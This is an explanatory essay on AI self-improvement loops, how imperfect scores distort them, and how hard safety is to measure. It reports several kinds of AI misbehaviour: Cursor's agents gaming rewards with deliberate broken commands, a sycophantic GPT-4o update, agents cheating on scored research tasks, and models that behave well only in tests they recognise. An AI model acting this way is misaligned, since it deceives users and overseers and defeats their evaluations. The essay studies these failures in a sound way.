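The training method calculates which small changes to the model would raise its average reward. This calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025 a cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

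Composer, the second model, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated coding tasks reproduce the computer well but the user poorly. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model. It then runs the new version on a set of benchmarks and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

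They found two cases of reward hacking:

- Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to issue a broken command deliberately, and so avoided a bad reward. Cursor now counts these commands as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost nothing for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

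Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use because customers notice when they don't get what they need. That is plausible, but in the second case it was Cursor's staff who noticed the fall in edits while monitoring the model. The reward was encouraging the questions, so without that monitoring the loop could have continued to favour a coding agent that wrote less and less code.

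Most of Composer's sessions are short, so feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours before a user sees the result. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work.

### The number of trials and the time they take

Few products have as much traffic as Cursor's. Suppose the coding assistant succeeds at 50% of its jobs and a new version would succeed at 51%. By the usual standard, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of trials needed for each version is

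n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%.

| Success rate of the new version (old version: 50%) | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 51% | 39,000 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 80% | 36 |

Tab receives 400 million requests a day, so the 78,000 needed for both versions in the first row would arrive in under 20 seconds. The comparison would actually take longer, because many requests lead to no suggestion and requests from one programmer aren't independent. If a company had to pay $60 for each trial, as in the earlier repair example, the same comparison would cost about $4.7 million.

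The table also shows what Greenblatt's few real-world checks could detect. A few dozen trials would be enough to discover that a system trained in simulation does far worse than a professional at a new job, but too few to choose between two successors that differ by one percentage point, which is the kind of choice an outer loop has to make repeatedly.

Having more customers doesn't make a slow outcome arrive sooner. If customers decide every three months whether to renew, the developer can complete at most four rounds a year. At that rate, the 99 rewrites that AIDE² tested in eight days would take about 25 years to test one after another. Testing them all at once would take three months but need almost four million customers, and no rewrite could build on an earlier one.

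Even very large companies avoid waiting for slow outcomes. According to Sigerson and colleagues, online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, and the company estimates the long-term effect from the short-term one.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

An AI company with many users can still draw the wrong conclusion from their reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

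The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings tend to favour agreeable answers, and in some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

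Before release, OpenAI ran its usual benchmarks, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. A small A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

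The only warning came from the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite their concerns because the users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

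By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, early usage and user feedback showed that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

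OpenAI also promised to change its review process. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour or personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It would also let some users try new models early and comment on them directly, and it would announce small updates along with their known limitations.

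Feedback from use contributed to both the mistake and its correction. The ratings and the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. An outer loop that selected on those results would have kept the sycophantic model. After the full release, OpenAI's staff could see how the model behaved with far more people, and they decided it wasn't what they wanted, despite the positive test results.

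### Using slow outcomes to correct fast scores

Long-term satisfaction takes years to measure, so a company that wants to give it more weight has to predict it from something it can measure sooner. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a drug meant to prevent deaths years later. They often measure a *surrogate*, an early result that stands in for the final outcome.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is safe. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The main requirement is that the surrogate captures everything about the treatment that matters for the outcome. If A is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

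P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

For the coding assistant, A could be the version a customer uses, S the share of its edits that survive for a month, and Y whether the customer renews after a year. The condition holds if customers with the same share of surviving edits are equally likely to renew whichever version they use. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical trials, describes these criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. One difficulty is that checking them directly requires data on the slow outcome, and the surrogate was meant to avoid the need for that data.

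#### A surrogate that misled doctors

Patients who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by enrolling patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly giving them either the drug or a placebo.

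After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). The researchers stopped giving both drugs. The patients had all done well on the surrogate, a count of irregular heartbeats, so the drugs must have harmed them in some way that the count didn't capture. Doctors who relied on the count would have gone on prescribing the drugs.

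#### Combining several early signals

A single surrogate may capture only part of a treatment's effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several. An analyst uses older records that contain both the early signals and the final outcome to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the signals. The analyst then applies the formula to everyone in a new experiment and compares the average predictions for the two groups. In a study of job training in California, employment over the first six quarters gave a good estimate of the effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if the analyst had waited for the real outcome.

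Suppose the assistant's developer finds in past records that 80% of customers who kept most of its edits for a month renewed, compared with 60% of those who didn't. In an A/B test, a new version raises the share of customers who keep most edits from 50% to 60%, so the predicted renewal rate rises from 70% to 72%. Detecting that increase in renewals would take about 8,100 customers per version and a year, while detecting the change in edits would take 385 customers per version and a month.

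*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions on which the method depends. The new experiment must assign people to groups fairly, as a random draw does. Prentice's condition must hold for the early signals taken together, after allowing for what the analyst knew about people beforehand. The relationship between the early signals and the final outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the old records.

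Companies have had some success with such predictions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with the results measured after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clearly beneficial after 63 days. Both figures can be true if most changes made no detectable difference, since it is easy to agree about those. An outer loop depends on the few changes that help, so it would lose more by relying on these predictions than the 95% figure suggests.

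*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways for a company to choose which customers to target. Decisions based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy, but decisions based on a surrogate index did. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the effect on revenue were indistinguishable from the results measured over 18 months.

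### When the correction fails

The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that a change rarely has opposite effects in the short and long run, but noted that systematic public evidence on this is scarce. Changes to content quality are among the exceptions. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other low-quality material. These users were more active on most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken a comparison group's. Flattery from a chatbot may similarly appeal to users at first but lose its appeal over time.

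Old records can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both short-term and long-term outcomes. For example, programmers with plenty of free time may use an assistant heavily this week and still be using it next year, without the first causing the second. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden causes lead a surrogate index to overestimate long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora, in which several methods that relied on observational data gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. They prefer to calibrate surrogates on past experiments, but that requires at least as many long experiments as there are signals in the index, and few companies have run enough. Companies also tend to stop obviously harmful experiments early,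 so they have little evidence of the long-term effects of bad changes.

The most serious limit for self-improvement is that a surrogate works well only for changes similar to those used to calibrate it. The workshop's experts warned against applying an index from experiments on notifications to experiments on ranking, and said that simple surrogates can perform poorly after radical changes to a product. An outer loop may produce such changes regularly. For example, past customers may have kept the assistant's edits because the code was good, but a later version could write code so tangled that nobody dares to remove it. Its edits would still survive, so the developer would predict more renewals while customers were becoming unhappy.

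Selecting on the surrogate index makes this more likely, because the loop can exploit the index like any other score. One expert gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 well.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and that even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate still works. The assistant's developer could leave a random group of customers on an old version for a year while the others receive every update. Comparing the two groups' renewal rates would show whether the year's changes had helped overall, and whether the index had predicted the size of the benefit. But by then the developer would be calibrating the index on versions that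 the loop had replaced long before.

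## When the goal that is hard to measure is safety

Dissatisfied customers eventually cancel their subscriptions, so a developer who waits long enough will find out whether the coding assistant is useful. The developer may never get such a signal about safety, because a version that would do serious harm in an unusual situation can work well for every customer until that situation arises.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), argued that powerful optimisation favours goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many strategies and see which ones work. Trial and error isn't enough to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because it takes understanding to tell whether the help was any good. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Institutions already tend to pursue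 the more measurable goal in such cases, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency by testing huge numbers of strategies against the measure. He fears that easily measured goals would eventually determine society's direction more than people's intentions do.

Christiano assumes that nobody has found a way to make AI systems try to do what people want, and that human reasoning becomes too weak, compared with reasoning developed by trial and error, to correct the measures as they go wrong. The second assumption is open to doubt, since people have long run schools and police forces on crude measures and revised them when the results were bad. It is more plausible for an outer loop that can go through a hundred versions in eight days. Christiano describes AI being used widely across society, but he thinks the same basic problems would occur inside an AI lab if progress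 were faster.

### How selection on capability affects safety

Suppose a developer picks the most capable of n versions and doesn't measure safety at all. If capability scores and safety follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected change in safety is

change = zₙ · ρ · σS

σS is the spread in safety among the versions, and zₙ is the expected maximum used earlier for choosing the best of n. With 100 versions, safety rises by half a standard deviation if the correlation is 0.2 and falls by the same amount if it is −0.2. If nothing else changed, ten rounds would move safety by five standard deviations, so even a weak correlation can have a large effect.

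The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems become safer as they become more capable. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that some harms occur because models aren't capable enough. For example, a model may fall for a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around its safety training, because it doesn't understand what the user is doing. The agents in AIDE² also cheated less on kernels as they improved, although the loop never selected for that. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests. Teams of AI agents also find solutions that are more effective but less aligned with what people want than single agents do, according to Anthropic, so a loop that selected for effectiveness would choose the teams.

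Mistakes about safety are also easier to miss. Anyone who uses a slow kernel can time it, but a good result on a safety test may mean either that an AI system is safe or that it is good at hiding its dangerous behaviour. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who doped for years without being caught.

### Which safety research can be checked

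*Alignment* research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could do this work as well as top human experts. He thinks there is a real chance that they could, but that the effort could fail in many ways.

Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research from conceptual research. An empirical researcher might train a model to resist jailbreaks and count how many still work. Others can check the result by repeating the experiment. A conceptual researcher might ask whether a safety argument that holds for today's models would hold for much more capable ones. The answer rests on argument and judgement, and experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer.

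People can evaluate such work by examining the output, perhaps with AI critics to point out faults, or by examining the process that produced it. For example, they could test whether a system that reasons honestly about questions with known answers also does so on questions that are harder to check. Carlsmith favours automating empirical research first and using it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. This seems sensible, but it is hard to check whether honesty carries over to questions whose answers can't be checked. Capability research has an advantage because developers would eventually see from revenue whether a new system was more useful, and they can usually try again after a failure.

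Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which developers first confirm that their agents aren't *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), then have them do the empirical work. They argue that such agents can still be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice the agents' mistakes.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

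Two experiments at Anthropic tested automated research on safety problems that do have a score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first, on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weaker model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

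Their measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (s − s_weak) / (s_strong − s_weak)

Here, s_weak is the teacher's accuracy, s_strong is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers, and s is the student's accuracy after training with the weak teacher. To use invented figures, if the teacher scored 60% and the student trained on correct answers scored 80%, a student that scored 70% after training with the weak teacher would have a PGR of 0.5.

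The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search. They also found ways to cheat. An agent could change its prediction for only one example and see whether the PGR went up, which revealed the correct answer. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak teacher. The researchers predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

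In tests on other tasks, the best method worked on both maths and coding, but another worked on maths and failed on coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the top methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method poorly, and this one attempt doesn't show whether the agents' methods work on large models.

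### Ten safety problems and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested teams of agents on ten well-known safety problems, one at a time. On each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could use one GPU for about half an hour. It was then scored on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents didn't see the test questions.

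For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, as HarnessOpt-Bench does. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the k shares and takes the kth root. A method that achieved 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so agents couldn't score well if they neglected a benchmark.

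| Problem | Behaviour tested | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of the goal instead of serving the user | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
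| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every problem, the best methods also improved results on a hidden benchmark, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also generally did better in Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents difficult scenarios and tests another in conversation. Petri was not used to choose these methods, so this is good evidence that the agents found more than tricks for particular benchmarks.

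The human comparison is weaker evidence, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat it as a direct comparison. The 28 researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities. On deception, Anthropic contrasts an average of 85% for the agents with 20% for the human ideas, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

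In another version of the paper, with the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the researchers claim that the methods "largely" preserve general ability. They needed the qualifier because scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the check on general abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

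Results also depended on having several benchmarks. Agents that optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark achieved 71% of the possible improvement on it, but 2% and −12% on two others. Even with several benchmarks, higher scores eventually brought little extra safety. On prompt injection, the winning method improved the Petri result by 6.6 points and a middle-ranked method improved it by 6.2. On deception, the middle-ranked method did as well as the winner. The researchers checked only four methods on each problem, so they can't tell whether the gains really stop.

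They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This is close to what a self-improving system would have to do to keep its successor safe. After 60 hours, the best version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But here the search selected on Petri's results, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The early version had also received some safety training beforehand, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

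A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the study. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The monitor relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning, which often revealed what they were doing. Anthropic warns that reading the reasoning may not work with future models.

### Rare failures and recognised tests

A developer learns something about a program's speed from every run, but most safety tests end with nothing going wrong. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In tests on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used 548 conversations for each version. A perfect result would show only that the failure rate was below about 0.5%. A model that did serious harm once in 100,000 conversations would pass such a test more than 99% of the time.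 If it had 100 million conversations a day, it would do such harm about 1,000 times a day.

An outer loop has to compare failure rates between versions, which takes even more trials. By the formula used earlier for A/B tests, distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000 takes about 470,000 trials per version, roughly 300 times as many as distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 55%. Testers can use hostile scenarios, such as those Petri generates, to make failures more common, but the results then don't show how often failures would occur in ordinary use.

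A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, much as drivers slow down for a speed camera. This is called *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model always behaves well in the share d of tests that it recognises and fails in a share u of the others. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − d) · u

Suppose two versions of a model pass every safety test they recognise as a test. Version A recognises 20% of tests and fails 10% of the rest, so its measured failure rate is 8%. Version B recognises 80% and fails 20% of the rest, so its measured rate is 4%. The loop would keep B, even though it is twice as likely to fail in real use.

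Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This shows that the model can recognise tests when asked to, but not that it behaves differently in them.

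In August's tests on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any version that showed more evaluation awareness than the original. They scored each conversation from 1, for no sign of awareness, to 10, for a model that said it was being tested and explained how it knew. The two original models averaged 1.000 and 1.002. These scores are reassuring, but the scale measures only what a model reveals in conversation, so a loop with this rule could keep a version that suspected it was being tested and didn't say so.

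### Safety tests as gates

A developer can use a safety test as a score for the loop to raise, or as a *gate* that every version must pass whatever its other scores. A gate gives the search less to exploit, because there is no reward for scoring above the pass mark. But repeated attempts weaken the gate. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.

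Chen, Wen and Kirchner needed a gate because the easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, they rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed this gate, including the one that scored highest on the combined safety measure, at 48. The best version that passed scored 21.6. The gate prevented the worst over-refusal, but the winning version only just passed, with the lower end of its confidence interval right at the limit.

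A release gate comes after the search, when a company tests a finished model and decides whether to release it. For example, OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update but released it despite some testers' doubts. A release gate is useful only if the company is willing to delay or cancel a release when a model fails. It also becomes less reliable if the company retrains a model until it passes the same tests, since the tests then become part of the score.

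### Where people are needed

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, think developers should aim for *co-improvement* instead of self-improvement. They want developers to build AI systems that are good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to analysing results, and to create benchmarks for that skill. They argue that this would be safer, because people could guide the work at every step, and faster, because people and AI systems are good at different things. Their position paper includes no experiments.

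The case for automating safety research is that if AI systems do most of the capability research while safety research still depends on people, safety will fall behind unless companies slow down. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, therefore argues for directing the work of the most advanced AI systems towards safety in particular. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect safety research to have trouble keeping up even when it is automated. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so methods for preventing them would take longer to test.

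The two experiments weaken the claim that co-improvement is faster, at least for problems that can be scored well. In August, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Guidance helped more in April, when agents made faster progress and reached a higher final score if people gave each one a different broad direction. Both teams still had to choose the tests and rules, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck.

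This suggests a division of labour that both sides could accept, in which agents search for methods and people check the benchmarks. An agent in the August experiment cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so it makes sense for agents to do the searching. People checked that each benchmark measured the intended behaviour by reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses before accepting it. If new models develop new kinds of failure faster than people can build and check tests for them, automated researchers will have no score to guide their work on those failures.

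## What imperfect scores do to the speed of self-improvement

Whether people can build new safety tests in time depends on how fast AI systems improve. If each version speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate until nobody can keep up. An imperfect score can weaken this feedback because a version may score higher without being much better at AI research.

### A small growth model

Economists who study innovation often describe research with a simple equation. Let A be the capability of the best AI system and R the amount of research effort that goes into improving it. Capability then grows at

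dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

Capability A grows at a proportional rate of R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as capability rises, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The exponent λ measures how progress scales with research effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

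If AI systems do the research but only part of a capability gain becomes research ability, R rises as A^τ, where τ measures transfer. Doubling capability doubles research effort when τ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.6 when τ is 0.7. The growth rate becomes A^(λτ − β), so growth accelerates only when λτ exceeds β.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so λ/β is 1.2. With full transfer, growth accelerates because this ratio is above 1. If τ is 0.7, multiplying the ratio by τ gives 0.84, and growth slows down. The table compares both cases with one in which AI doesn't contribute to research, holding computing power constant.

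| Case | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in capability | Doubling time after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Full transfer (τ = 1) | 1.26 times the initial rate | Half as long |
| Partial transfer (τ = 0.7) | 0.83 times | 1.7 times as long |
| No feedback (τ = 0) | 0.32 times | 32 times as long |

A loop that would accelerate with full transfer therefore slows down, although it still does far better than research without AI. In this example, growth accelerates only if τ is above 0.83.

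If only a tenth of each measured gain is real, as in the earlier example of selection on a very noisy score, growth is ten times slower but still accelerates when λτ exceeds β. The slowdown is worse if the real share shrinks as systems improve. This could happen if stronger models' mistakes are harder for a verifier to spot, as they were in Song and colleagues' experiments. In the full-transfer case, a drop of about a fifth in the real share with every tenfold rise in capability would be enough to stop the acceleration.

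Companies do not hold computing power constant, and adding more can speed up progress even when the feedback is weak. But if computing power limits experiments, extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips, and λ will be lower than it looks.

### Work that stays slow

Research effort may also lag behind capability because AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose 80% of the work runs 50 times faster and the other 20% can't be sped up. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of training code shows that such gains are possible on a task with a good score. The whole job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/50 = 0.216 of the original time, so it runs about 4.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the whole job would be only five times faster.

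The figure of 4.6 holds only if people freed from the fast work can do the slow work. In a team with eight programmers and two people who choose the experiments, faster programming won't produce more well-chosen experiments unless the programmers can choose them too.

People can work around a bottleneck when more of the fast work can replace some of the slow work. For example, a researcher can ask agents to try all ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which to try. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. This workaround fails if the ten experiments need more chips than the company has. It also doesn't help with a training run that has to last a month, or with the slow deployment that Reed's argument depends on.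 It doesn't help much either when the slow part is judging the results, which was the agents' main weakness in the shadow evaluations.

The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how strict its bottlenecks are. If half of a researcher's job were work that code couldn't replace, even instant coding would at most double the amount of useful code, a point made in a discussion of Kwa's estimate of researcher productivity. Likewise, an eightfold rise would be possible only if the other work had been no more than an eighth of the job. Therefore, either researchers have found ways around the bottleneck or much of the extra code is less useful than the old code. Kwa (2026) assumes that the code's quality and wordiness haven't changed, and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly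 an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* breaks the feedback into separate effects, such as how a more capable AI model affects the rate of algorithmic progress. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of its nine authors, summarise the results in a note for METR. They consider that effect the most uncertain part of the economic model, and describe their estimates of its parameters as a very loose first draft.

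An acceleration might fade if data, experiments or computing power ran short. It might also fade if models became better at AI research without becoming better at much else, or found algorithms that helped only with particular skills. Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they conclude that nobody can yet rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

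Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, is more sceptical. METR notes that he reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. He argues that AI development is better described as *lossy* self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors but the process loses part of the benefit. In the growth model, however, a loop that loses the same share of every gain can still accelerate, so Lambert's case depends on the losses growing with capability or on research ability lagging behind.

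The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce a runaway acceleration. He also thinks benchmarks overstate how capable AI systems are at real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

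Naam's comparison is useful because the tasks came from actual work, but his 5-to-10-fold estimate is much less certain. It depends on how strongly better models speed up research, and Whitfill and Cunningham consider that effect the most uncertain. His November essay also uses little or no data from Anthropic because, he says, the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Yet earlier that month METR had reported evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic.

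### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up a company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

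The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affect this estimate a good deal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. People outside the company, who see only its released models, would have seen less evidence of a change.

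The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how benchmark tasks vary in difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others.

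Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their judgement also draws on interviews and internal data, so it isn't simply the index result rounded up.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

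METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times its earlier rate. If the speedup is the lower figure of 1.3, AI would be adding only about a quarter to the earlier rate.

The evidence for the 80% is less direct than the evidence for the doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, an obvious alternative explanation, didn't cause the acceleration. But it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

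A new training method can also cause an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures, apparently because developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An unusually slow earlier period can also make later growth look like a larger acceleration. METR lists Anthropic's unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

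Nearly all AI's help so far has gone to human researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described early signs that it soon might. This supports METR's (2026) criticism in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

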